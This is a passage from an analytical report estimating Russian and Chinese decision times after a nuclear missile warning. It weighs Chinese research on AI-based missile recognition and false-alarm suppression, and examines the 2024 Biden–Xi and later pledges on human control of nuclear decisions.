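where *F* is the attacking missile's flight time, *A* is the time from its launch until an alert reaches a command centre, and *L* is the time the defender needs to send an order and get its own missiles clear of their silos. *D* has to cover finding the leader, briefing him and deciding. Neither Russia nor China publishes these figures, so the budgets below combine outside estimates with simple calculations. Any step could be off by a minute or two.

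### Flight and launch times

A missile from Montana that peaks at 1,200 kilometres takes about 28 minutes to travel the 8,300 kilometres to silos south-west of Moscow, and about 31 minutes to travel the 10,000 kilometres to the silo fields in western China. These figures leave out the extra minute or so that the missile spends getting up to speed. A missile from a submarine in the Philippine Sea, 3,400 kilometres from the silo field near Ordos, could hit that field in about 16 minutes on an ordinary trajectory, or sooner on a flatter one.

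The launch times come from *A Route to Armageddon*, an October 2022 talk by an MIT weapons specialist (Postol, 2022). Postol allows Russia two to four minutes to encode, send and authenticate an order, one to three minutes for crews to carry out the launch procedures, and one minute for the missile to reach a safe distance, so *L* is four to eight minutes. These are one critic's estimates, and some of his slides date from 2009. The Chinese budget uses the same figures because there are no comparable ones for China. A 1975 RAND estimate for American Minuteman missiles, about seven minutes, is in the same range.

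The budgets also assume that the defender's missiles have warheads on them, which may overstate China's readiness. According to Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a blog post on the Chinese military, most warheads once had to travel by truck from central storage, and saving a minute on the alert is pointless for any missile that still depends on this. The Pentagon thinks that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate this. He adds that the Pentagon may have other sources.

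### Russia's budget

If the radar station near Murmansk, whose status is uncertain, contributes nothing, a missile from Montana would come into view of Russia's other northern radars about 13 minutes after launch. Postol allows one more minute for the radars to track the missiles and estimate the size and direction of the attack. Impact is then 14 minutes away, and Russia needs the last 4 to 8 of those minutes to launch. Leaders who relied on radar alone would therefore have 6 to 10 minutes to decide.

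Working satellites would give Russian leaders much more time to decide. There is no public estimate of the Tundra satellites' alert time, but if an alert arrived three to five and a half minutes after launch, as it may in China, Russian leaders would have 14.5 to 21 minutes. They would have no radar confirmation for roughly the first ten minutes, compared with one minute in Ryabikhin's estimate.

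A missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time. Postol estimates that Russian leaders would get seven to eight minutes of radar warning of an American Trident missile. After one minute for tracking and four to eight for the order and launch, they would have three minutes to decide at best, half a minute with the middle values, and at worst would be two minutes too late. Silos farther from the submarine would have longer.

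Postol allows one to three minutes for a conference of military and civilian leaders, so the whole process fits in the available time only if nearly every step goes quickly. His table includes no time for finding the people who must attend. If Ryabikhin is right that permission requires codes from two of the three nuclear briefcases, Russia has to reach at least two of the people who hold them.

A false alert on 25 January 1995 shows how early the deadline would come. A research rocket launched from Norway took almost 12 minutes to reach its peak of 1,383 kilometres and more than 22 minutes to come down. A Russian leader who mistook it for a submarine-launched missile would have had to order a launch while the rocket was still climbing. Russia then had a full set of nine Oko satellites in elongated orbits. Postol calls the incident "the dog that didn't bark", presumably because the satellites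 detected no attack from the American missile fields.

### What the Pentagon's figures mean for China

The Department of Defense writes in its December 2025 report that Chinese satellites can "reportedly" detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and that an alert is "sent to a command center within three to four minutes". According to Korda, this was the first report in its series to describe the performance of China's warning system in such detail.

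The sentence is ambiguous about whether the three to four minutes include the 90 seconds. They probably do, because launch is the only starting point it mentions. If the alert time starts at detection, the alert arrives 4.5 to 5.5 minutes after launch. Neither Korda, who quotes the sentence, nor Erickson (2025), who repeats both figures in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, resolves the ambiguity. The Chinese budget therefore uses the full range, from 3 to 5.5 minutes.

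The Pentagon also says "reportedly", which means it is passing on a claim without naming the source. Its wording covers only intercontinental missiles, and an alert at a command centre still has to reach Xi Jinping. (Some Chinese researchers give a figure of 90 seconds, but for an American decision rather than for detection.) Chinascope, a site that translates Chinese texts, relays a looser claim by Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile forces, that China's system can detect a nuclear missile attack within minutes of launch. This is compatible with the Pentagon's figures but too vague to confirm them.

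If a Chinese satellite has a view of Montana, which is uncertain, leaders would have 17.5 to 24 minutes between the alert and the last moment to give an order. But China's north-eastern radar would not detect the missile until about 16 minutes after launch. Tracking would take another minute, so confirmation would come at 17 minutes, leaving 6 to 10 minutes to decide. Russian leaders would have the same amount of time, because the missile's longer flight to China makes up for the later radar detection.

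| Minutes after launch | Satellite alert | Radar confirmation | Last moment for the order | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana to western Russia | 3–5.5 (assumed) | 14 | 20–24 | 28 |
| Montana to western China | 3–5.5 | 17 | 23–27 | 31 |
| Philippine Sea to Ordos | 3–5.5 (assumed) | 5 | 8–12 | 16 |

### China without radar confirmation

If China's leaders did not require radars to confirm a satellite warning, they could order a launch 11.5 to 14 minutes earlier, but the last possible moment for the order would stay the same. They would gain little by ordering a launch earlier, since they could spend the wait assembling, questioning the satellite operators and preparing the missile crews. Time pressure is therefore a weak reason to drop this requirement for an attack by land-based missiles. Korda thinks China's combination of satellites and radars would work much like the American and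 Russian systems, which he says rely on dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two different types of sensor.

The decision is harder if radar confirmation never comes, which might happen because the radar is broken, faces the wrong way or has been blinded by the attacker. Postol argues that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could prevent a warning radar from searching the sky behind the explosion for tens of minutes, longer than most of these time budgets. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation could not then respond until the attack had landed. But the explosion would itself be strong evidence of an attack, and other sensors could detect it.

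### China under submarine attack

The Pentagon gives no alert time for submarine-launched missiles. If its figures for intercontinental missiles also apply to them, an attack on Ordos from the Philippine Sea would leave 2.5 to 9 minutes after the satellite alert. Requiring radar confirmation as well would only reduce this to 2.5 to 7 minutes. The missile would rise into view of a working radar near Shanghai within about four minutes, and tracking it would take another minute, so confirmation would arrive at about the same time as the alert.

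China would have no time to decide if the missile's flight time only equalled the time needed for the alert, the order and the launch, which is between 7 and 13.5 minutes. If those steps took 13.5 minutes, a submarine about 2,500 kilometres from its target would be close enough to leave no decision time. If they took 7 minutes, it would have to fire from less than 1,000 kilometres away or use a flatter trajectory. If officers also needed five minutes to reach Xi and explain the alert, decision time would run out at flight times of 12 to 18.5 minutes. The flight time of the attack from the Philippine Sea falls within that range.

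### Which steps automation can shorten

| Step | Minutes | What automation could save |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight | 16–31 | Nothing |
| Satellite detection | Up to 1.5 | Perhaps some seconds, since the missile must climb clear of cloud and burn long enough to give a track |
| Processing and sending the satellite alert | 1.5–4 | Most of it |
| Waiting for the missile to come into radar view | About 4 for a nearby submarine, 13–16 for Montana | Nothing |
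| Radar tracking | 1 | Part of it, since the computer needs several positions to calculate a path |
| Finding and briefing the leader | Unknown | Some of the calling and explaining, but it cannot make him available |
| Sending and authenticating the order | 2–4 | Most of it, with a direct link to the launchers |
| Launch procedures | 1–3 | Most of it, but only by removing checks that crews perform |
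| Missile getting clear of its silo | 1 | Nothing |

Suppose a state automated only the messages and left people to make the decision and carry out the launch. If the alert reached the command centre half a minute after detection and the order took half a minute to reach the crews, Chinese leaders facing the Philippine Sea attack would have 9.5 to 11.5 minutes after the satellite alert instead of 2.5 to 9. The Russian time budget for an attack by a nearby submarine has no satellite alert to speed up, but the faster order alone would leave 1.5 to 4.5 minutes to spare. Without it, the result ranges from two minutes too late to three minutes to spare.

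Ordinary software can format an alert and relay a coded order in seconds, so these time savings don't require machine learning. A machine-learning model might recognise a faint missile plume a little sooner, and if it also raised fewer false alarms, leaders could spend less of their time wondering whether a warning is real.

Removing the launch crews would save another one to three minutes, but it would also remove some of the last people able to stop a mistaken order. Similarly, if a duty officer takes 30 seconds to review an alert before releasing it, removing him gives the leader 30 more seconds but a less reliable warning.

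### Does a short deadline mean an automatic launch?

Postol argues that American firepower and poor Russian satellites have forced Russia into a posture in which "under certain conditions its nuclear forces will be launched automatically". If leaders might have no time to decide, a state determined to retaliate would have a motive to build a machine that can launch without them.

But the motive is weaker than Postol suggests, and a motive does not show that the machine exists. His own table includes a conference of leaders. He inferred from the Tundra satellites' orbits that they could still detect missiles only against the background of space, but specialists now think they can probably detect them against the Earth too. His slides also reproduce a reply by three Russian experts, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Yesin, who wrote that Russia could detect an attack in time. They were too optimistic about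 Russia's new satellite constellation, which they expected to be complete by 2020. By then Russia had launched only four of the satellites.

A state with too little time can also decide against launching before impact and instead rely on the submarines and mobile launchers that survive. Or its leaders could approve a launch in advance and leave officers to check whether the conditions for it have been met. That would be dangerous too, but a person would still send the order.

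If a warning leaves almost no time for a decision, there is good reason to expect automated sensing and fast transmission, which Russia appears to have and China is building. But the short time is very weak evidence of whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Better evidence would have to come from the command system itself, such as a crew procedure or a design document showing that an order can go out without anyone sending it.

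## Weighing Chinese research on AI in early warning and command

China has not published a crew procedure or design document for its warning system, but its military engineers and strategists write a good deal about how one could work. The engineers, many of them at PLA academies, publish methods for recognising missiles and filtering out false alarms. Their papers are evidence of what the PLA could build. The strategists write about how AI might affect China's ability to retaliate, and their articles are better evidence of Chinese officers' worries than of any equipment.

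Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who has written a book on Chinese strategy, thinks outsiders can learn a lot from such writing. In the ChinaTalk interview *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, she explains that an army has to teach its students and pass information around, and that a country can't deter anyone with forces it keeps entirely secret. But she does not expect open sources to reveal China's war plans or the exact specifications of its weapons, and the software in a warning centre is the same kind of secret. She also found Chinese journal articles on military AI that cite American authors, so an article that looks like Chinese thinking may partly report an American debate.

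### How a fused missile-recognition model works

A missile-recognition program classifies objects that sensors have already detected. *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes one built around a fuzzy neural network. Four of the five researchers worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. The team wanted to replace older methods that were inefficient and performed poorly with noise.

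The model works in repeated rounds:

1. Several sensors each measure several features of the object. A radar might measure its speed and the strength of its echo, and an infrared sensor its brightness.
2. The program converts each measurement into a number between 0 and 1. An object can then count as 0.7 "hot", where a simple rule would have to call it hot or not hot.
3. A neural network combines these numbers into a score for each type of object. Training examples determine how much weight each number gets.
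4. The program merges this result with the result from the next moment.
5. It compares the merged result with a threshold. If the result falls short, the program runs another round. Once the result reaches the threshold, the program stops and gives its verdict.

The second and third steps follow the usual design of a fuzzy neural network, and the details of this one may differ.

Some invented numbers show how the rounds add up. Suppose each round gives a score of 80% for "missile" and the threshold is 95%. A standard rule for merging two independent scores *a* and *b*, if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, is

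*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

The score then reaches 94% after two rounds and 98% after three, so the program stops there. But successive rounds are not independent. If sunlight glinted off a cloud throughout all three, the score would climb just as it would for a real missile, even though the second and third rounds added almost no new evidence.

Fusion can be done without machine learning. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* describes a model that weights each recognition method by its reliability and by how well its result agrees with the others. The model also uses expert knowledge and updates its combined result over time with a mathematical theory of uncertain evidence. In simulations, it suppressed odd results from individual methods.

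This is useful when a sensor is broken. In a warning centre, though, the outlying result might come from the one radar that detects nothing when a satellite indicates an attack. If three of four methods used satellite data, they could outvote the radar.

These papers may also have little to do with deciding whether China is under attack. In missile defence, recognition usually means picking out the warhead from decoys and debris so that an interceptor can hit it, and a mistake wastes an interceptor. The same program could help assess an attack, but its existence is not evidence that anyone uses it for that.

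Richter and Tom cite a study by staff of a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, who wanted to make missile detection faster and more automatic by combining data from many sensors. The research continued in 2026, when Sun, Qin and colleagues published another method in *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*. Track residuals are the gaps between an object's actual position and the position predicted by a model of its flight, so at least part of their approach is ordinary physics.

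### Teaching software to recognise a false alarm

Infrared satellites detect many heat sources that are not missiles. Li, Yan and colleagues (2020) report in *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* that the main American system registered more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which only 403 were missiles. Software or operators presumably sorted out most of the others before they became false alarms.

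They list many causes of false alarms. The Moon and passing spacecraft can reflect sunlight into the sensor while moving across its view much as a missile would. Snow, desert, calm sea and ice crystals in high, thin cloud also reflect sunlight, and forest fires and factories give off heat. In December 1990 an American satellite warned of a missile a few hours before Iraq launched a Scud, but it had detected a B-52 bomber in flight. Electronic noise and faults in hardware or software can also set off an alarm when nothing is there.

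Most of the remedies are conventional signal processing. One example is the choice between two ways of finding a faint moving target. The program can apply a threshold to each image and then link the detections into a track, which is simple and fast. Or it can follow every candidate across several images before deciding which tracks are real. The second way finds dim targets better and produces fewer false alarms, but it needs so much computing and storage that it has trouble keeping up in real time. Faster computers would therefore reduce false alarms here without any AI.

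Li and colleagues propose using machine learning in the last stage. Engineers would build a library of known false targets from maps of hot spots and reflective ground, weather satellite data and predicted orbits, then use it to train a classifier, perhaps a neural network. When an object crossed the alarm threshold, the classifier would check the object's time, position, brightness and shape against what it had learned. If it classified the object as a false target, it would alert the operators to help them decide, and record the event for future training.

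This design gets around the lack of recordings of a nuclear attack because the classifier learns mostly from fires and glints, which are plentiful. It leaves the operators in charge, so it is level 2 automation on the four-level scale. There is good reason to keep them in charge, because even an accurate classifier could miss an attack. If a classifier sorted 99% of the American events of 2014 correctly, it would pass about 76 harmless events as missiles and dismiss about four real ones. Four misses scattered over a year of test launches would hardly matter, but the classifier might miss a new missile with an unfamiliar plume every time, even in an attack with a hundred of them.

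Warning satellites mainly use two narrow infrared bands, around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, which cut out much of the Earth's background radiation, but large fires are also bright in these bands. Li (2021) found that most fire pixels radiated more strongly between 4.19 and 4.48 micrometres and that rocket plumes had a different pattern. An engineer could use that difference to write a fixed rule for telling them apart, based on physics alone.

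The same doctoral student, Li Wenjie, led this study, the 2020 review and *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019). Richter and Tom cite the 2019 and 2020 papers as two studies, but these papers are better evidence of one group's interest in false alarms than of a broad PLA programme.

The 2020 review also lists two American false alarms that its own classifier could not have caught. In November 1979 technicians mistakenly ran a program simulating a Soviet attack, and the warning appeared at three command centres at once. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made the displays show randomly changing numbers of incoming missiles. In both cases the false data entered downstream of the satellites, where a program trained to recognise fires and clouds has nothing to examine. The review notes that a check of the original data showed the 1979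 attack was not real.

### Does fusion remove the second check?

Richter and Tom think a Chinese officer might not be able to make that kind of check in time. They conclude that China's early warning counterstrike posture "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards", meaning a two-sensor rule. They cite the PLA's emphasis on speed, the fusion papers, and Chinese analysts who expect AI to improve sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. They think the PLA would rather reduce false alarms with better software than with rules that slow its response.

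The formula for merging scores shows what worries the researchers. In an invented example, a satellite and a radar each give a probability that an attack is real, and a program merges the two.

| Satellite | Radar | Merged verdict | Do both sensors confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 98% | Yes |
| 98% | 50% | 98% | No, the radar adds nothing |
| 99.9% | 5% | 98% | No, the radar contradicts the satellite |

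An officer who saw only the merged result could not tell these cases apart. The third is the most dangerous, because a very high-confidence reading from one sensor has outweighed a reading of almost nothing from another. If a software fault caused the satellite's high confidence, the radar reading would have been correct.

Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence. They say some evidence would suggest that it has one, such as the use of fused results only to advise officers and not as the basis for nuclear use, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or more open discussion of false alarms by Chinese leaders. Richter and Tom find little of this in Chinese journals so far.

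Some of this evidence may already be in the 2020 review, which is cited for the opposite purpose. The classifier it describes uses only satellite data and advises an operator. The classifier is only a proposal, but the fusion models on the other side of the argument are also proposals.

The bigger weakness is that Richter and Tom infer a missing rule from technical journals. They are more convincing about how a safeguard could fail than about whether China has one, because engineers writing about infrared noise have no reason to discuss who must confirm an attack before Xi Jinping receives a recommendation, and an officer who knew the rule probably couldn't publish it. Given the timing, China also has little reason to drop such a rule for an attack from the American interior, and Korda expects it to follow the American practice.

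Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft give off so little heat and fly so unpredictably that confirming them with two kinds of sensor may be impossible. One Chinese analyst admits that people can't keep up with the number of satellite images needed to track stealth aircraft. Reviewing those images is an obvious use for image-recognition software. But Chinese military writers discuss detecting these targets mainly as a step toward shooting them down. Richter and Tom reasonably treat this work as air and missile defence, not as preparation for launching nuclear weapons on warning.

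### What a shared cause does to two sensors

A second sensor is less useful the more often both sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause that triggers both sensors. That cause occurs 1 time in 1,000. The sensors' remaining false alarms, 0.9% each, coincide by chance less than 1 time in 10,000. The probability of a joint false alarm is therefore 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times as high as before. The next table varies the assumptions.

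| Assumption | Chance that both sensors raise a false alarm |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% have a shared cause | About 1 in 930 |
| 10% at first, then better software halves each sensor's separate errors | About 1 in 980 |
| 10% at first, then engineers halve the shared errors | About 1 in 1,700 |

The last two rows are relevant to the Chinese research. A classifier that recognises forest fires reduces the satellite errors that the radar doesn't share, since a fire does not appear on radar as a missile. When most joint false alarms come from causes that affect both sensors, the classifier hardly changes the chance of one. It would still spare crews many false alarms from the satellite alone, and Li Wenjie's group warns that frequent false alarms make crews less alert.

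A fusion model can itself be a shared cause of error. If it has learned something wrong, it can signal an attack that neither sensor would have signaled alone. A conventional missile fired during a war can also be a shared cause, because both sensors would correctly detect it, but it could be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

The PLA's real error rates are secret, so the tables can't show how safe its system is. But they suggest that an inspector should first ask how much of the same software processes both the satellite and radar reports before anyone compares them.

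### Missed attacks and false alarms

The best-known survey of Chinese writing on military AI is Lora Saalman's 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language texts. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the writers she reviewed were mainly concerned with preventing false negatives, or missed attacks, while American military analysts were more concerned with false alarms. That preference would be worrying in a country moving toward launch on warning.

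But the review was broader than that summary suggests, and included work from an academy for armoured forces and a fibre-optics laboratory. Saalman calls the review "preliminary" in *Fear of False Negatives*. Most of what she found was methodical work on improving existing equipment, and a count of such papers can't show where the PLA sets the threshold on a warning satellite.

Saalman also uses "false negative" more loosely than an engineer would. When Gady (2018) asked her about the term in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, she described a fear that China could not anticipate an attack or respond quickly enough, including that another country's new technology would catch it off guard. China could relieve that fear by buying a new weapon, without changing any sensor.

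In the same interview she said Chinese planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, especially one caused by an enemy feeding false information into their systems. She thought this helped explain China's interest in quantum encryption. She saw no sign that China would put AI directly into a nuclear weapon, but thought early warning, decision support, targeting and simulation were all candidates for more AI. She found the position on AI in Chinese nuclear command itself "opaque at best".

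The review also predates China's new missile silos, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese engineers worry about now. In 2018 China had a small force and stored nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so it made sense to worry more about missed attacks.

Some later writers discuss false alarms directly. On 20 July 2021 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, published an article in which an expert used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom, who report the article, also cite Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel who wrote in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces in all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom read Zhou's comment as indirect criticism of China's own posture as well as the American one.

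The *PLA Daily* article is some of the better evidence that the PLA does not want a level 4 system, because the military's own newspaper would be unlikely to publish criticism of a project its leaders had approved. But it is one expert's opinion, and the argument is about machines that retaliate. An officer could agree with all of it and still work on software for assessing whether an attack is happening, such as a fusion model.

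### What the PLA wants AI to do

More recent surveys are less about nuclear weapons than their titles or press coverage may suggest. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers, for a RAND report published in March, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The PLA hopes to connect those steps more closely, combine information from different domains, get several automated systems to work together, and send data more reliably. Logistics also comes up often.

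The missile-recognition engineers are attempting something close to combining information from different domains, so the fusion papers fit a wider effort. However, the RAND review concerns military operations in general, and a kill chain for sinking a ship differs from a procedure for authorising nuclear retaliation. Wang and colleagues also find that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise how hard this integration will be, and that it could create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

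A small circle of researchers writes the specialist surveys of AI and Chinese nuclear forces. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) is the Chinese counterpart to Shakirov's Russian bibliography. Yuan (2026), published in May, covers Chinese interest in AI, from command systems to autonomous nuclear weapons, and the problems the PLA faces in adopting it. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), published in February for SIPRI, where Su also works, compares the three countries. These researchers know the sources well, but an assessor should not count each new survey as independent confirmation of earlier ones.

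### The fear that American AI could find Chinese missiles

The largest recent review of the strategic writing is a *New York Times* investigation by Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, published on 23 November 2026. Buckley read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports warnings by Chinese researchers that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

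The fear predates the current generation of AI. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese National Defense University scholar who argued in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. In 2019 another Chinese analyst wrote that America's growing ability to detect and track missiles was weakening China's deterrent. AI adds a plausible way to do the hardest part, searching huge numbers of images for a few dozen vehicles that may be under a bridge or in a tunnel.

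According to *La Nouvelle Tribune*'s *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), the investigation reports fears and forecasts, not a demonstrated US ability to locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. The investigation also contains no official Chinese statement.

Chinese authors in the review also worry about their own systems. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that two PLA institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. This is a more serious objection to AI in warning than the one in the *PLA Daily* article, because it applies even if a person always gives the order. Philip Reiner, a co-author of the primer on nuclear command, told Buckley something similar about AI in general. He said nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but it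 will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

The Rocket Force is also interested in using AI to aid attacks. Other studies in the review examine how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past enemy defences. As with Russia's Poseidon, software that steers a weapon after launch has no part in the decision to launch it.

### The 90-second decision

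The most quoted claim in the investigation comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the institute behind the 2013 textbook. They wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by adding AI and other technologies to its decision systems. Clubic rightly describes this as a scenario, since the figure was not measured on any American system.

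The starting figure looks too high because it is roughly the whole time between the warning of an intercontinental missile and its impact, and the decision takes only part of that. AI could shorten the assessment and briefing before the decision, but 90 seconds would barely be enough for the president to join the call and hear what had happened.

A faster decision would matter most to China if the United States were hunting its mobile launchers. Suppose a launcher starts driving at 40 kilometres an hour as soon as a satellite spots it, and an American missile needs 30 minutes to arrive. If the United States took 30 minutes to decide to fire, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres when the missile landed. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds would shrink that radius to 21 kilometres. The area would fall by almost three-quarters, but about 1,400 square kilometres would remain, less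 any ground the launcher couldn't reach by road. Shortening the decision alone wouldn't make mobile missiles easy to destroy, because an American commander would also need to keep tracking the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight, or use something closer and faster.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, judging by open sources, sometimes by citing outdated or inaccurate projections. It compares their discussions to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The 90-second claim fits that pattern, though American military AI has advanced quickly since then, and some of what the experts feared may now be closer to reality.

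An exaggerated fear can still influence what China builds. If Chinese planners believe that AI will expose their mobile launchers, they will have more reason to rely on launching silo missiles before incoming warheads hit them, and therefore on the satellites, radars and recognition software that warn of an attack.

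## Testing what Russia and China have pledged on human control

Xi Jinping has publicly agreed that people should make the decision that follows a warning, whatever software China builds into its warning system. Russia's position is harder to establish and has to be inferred from its doctrine and its votes at the United Nations. An assessor needs to know who made a pledge, its exact wording, which step between detection and launch it covers, and whether an outsider could tell if a state broke it.

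### The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and each government published its own account. The American one is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces the main Chinese one. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson added detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), and Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a short item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

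| Text | On nuclear use | On military AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Main Chinese readout | The same, with "stressed" for "affirmed" | Nothing |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | The same as the American text | Develop it with "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
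| Xinhua item | Human control "instead of AI" | Nothing |

The nuclear commitment is the same in all four texts. The main Chinese readout leaves out the sentence on military AI, but the spokesperson's overview includes it, so the omission is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees another sign of reluctance in the placement of the nuclear line as the last sentence of the readout's main body. It also mentions earlier reports that Washington had been pushing an unwilling Beijing toward such an agreement. The reports are better evidence than the placement, since the end of a paragraph on AI is a natural place for the nuclear line.

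The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It rules out level 4 automation, where the machine decides, but not levels 1 to 3. Software could detect an attack, merge the satellite and radar data, rate the threat and recommend a response without violating the pledge, as long as Xi made the decision. This is true even if he based his decision on a false alarm. If Richter and Tom are right that China lacks a two-sensor rule, that does not violate the pledge either.

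Neither government defined "control", so the pledge, like Russia's decree, does not clearly forbid a launch that a leader approved in advance.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), from December 2025, quotes broader wording from a policy that France and Britain describe as long-standing. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" would cover warning and decision support, and "executing" would cover the order and the launch. Britain and France may give themselves latitude in interpreting "critical", but their promise does at least address the steps where most of the automation is.

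Nobody outside China can check the 2024 pledge. Neither readout provides for inspections or an exchange of information, and a satellite photograph of a command post can't show what its software is allowed to do. Even after a launch, outsiders might not be able to tell whether a person or a program had started it. The pledge is still useful evidence of intent. A Chinese officer who proposed an automatic launch system would be contradicting a published statement by his president.

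### What followed the pledge

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Lowy Institute reports that he also called it a starting point, with significant work still to do through military channels.

In the two years after Lima, the American and Chinese governments seem to have had no official talks in which they could have agreed on what "human control" means. Their first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, before the pledge, are not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters story. Their last meeting on arms control was in November 2023, a year before the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's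 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Officials met quietly in 2026 on the sidelines of other gatherings, but to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

The paragraphs on nuclear policy in China's November 2025 white paper do not mention AI, although the paper would have been an obvious place to repeat the pledge.

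Talks on AI in general have gone further. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and said Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Days later Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain "under human control". President Donald Trump had already written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that China's summary of the talks spoke of continuing the dialogue and preventing the misuse of AI. That commitment is much looser than the one in Lima because it doesn't mention any particular weapon or decision.

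In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin came closer to addressing decision support than the Lima pledge, which leaves out AI's influence on decisions. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. But he was criticising the American military, and he did not say how much influence China would consider excessive in its own command posts.

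### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three presidents. In a joint declaration they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985.

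The declaration sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that there was no time frame. It also reports that Putin said the text set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, writes that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other issues, but neither Reuters nor City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a Chinese account, reports this. None of these accounts reports any mention of AI in nuclear forces.

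The declaration therefore does not cover any step from detection to launch. An outsider can check only whether the dialogue takes place, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. The five recognised nuclear powers endorsed the same line about nuclear war in January 2022, and within weeks Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the United States had broken off its strategic stability talks with Russia.

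Two details are more encouraging. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts to their arsenals. If the dialogue begins, it would be a natural place for all three governments to discuss AI in warning and command.

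### What Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed

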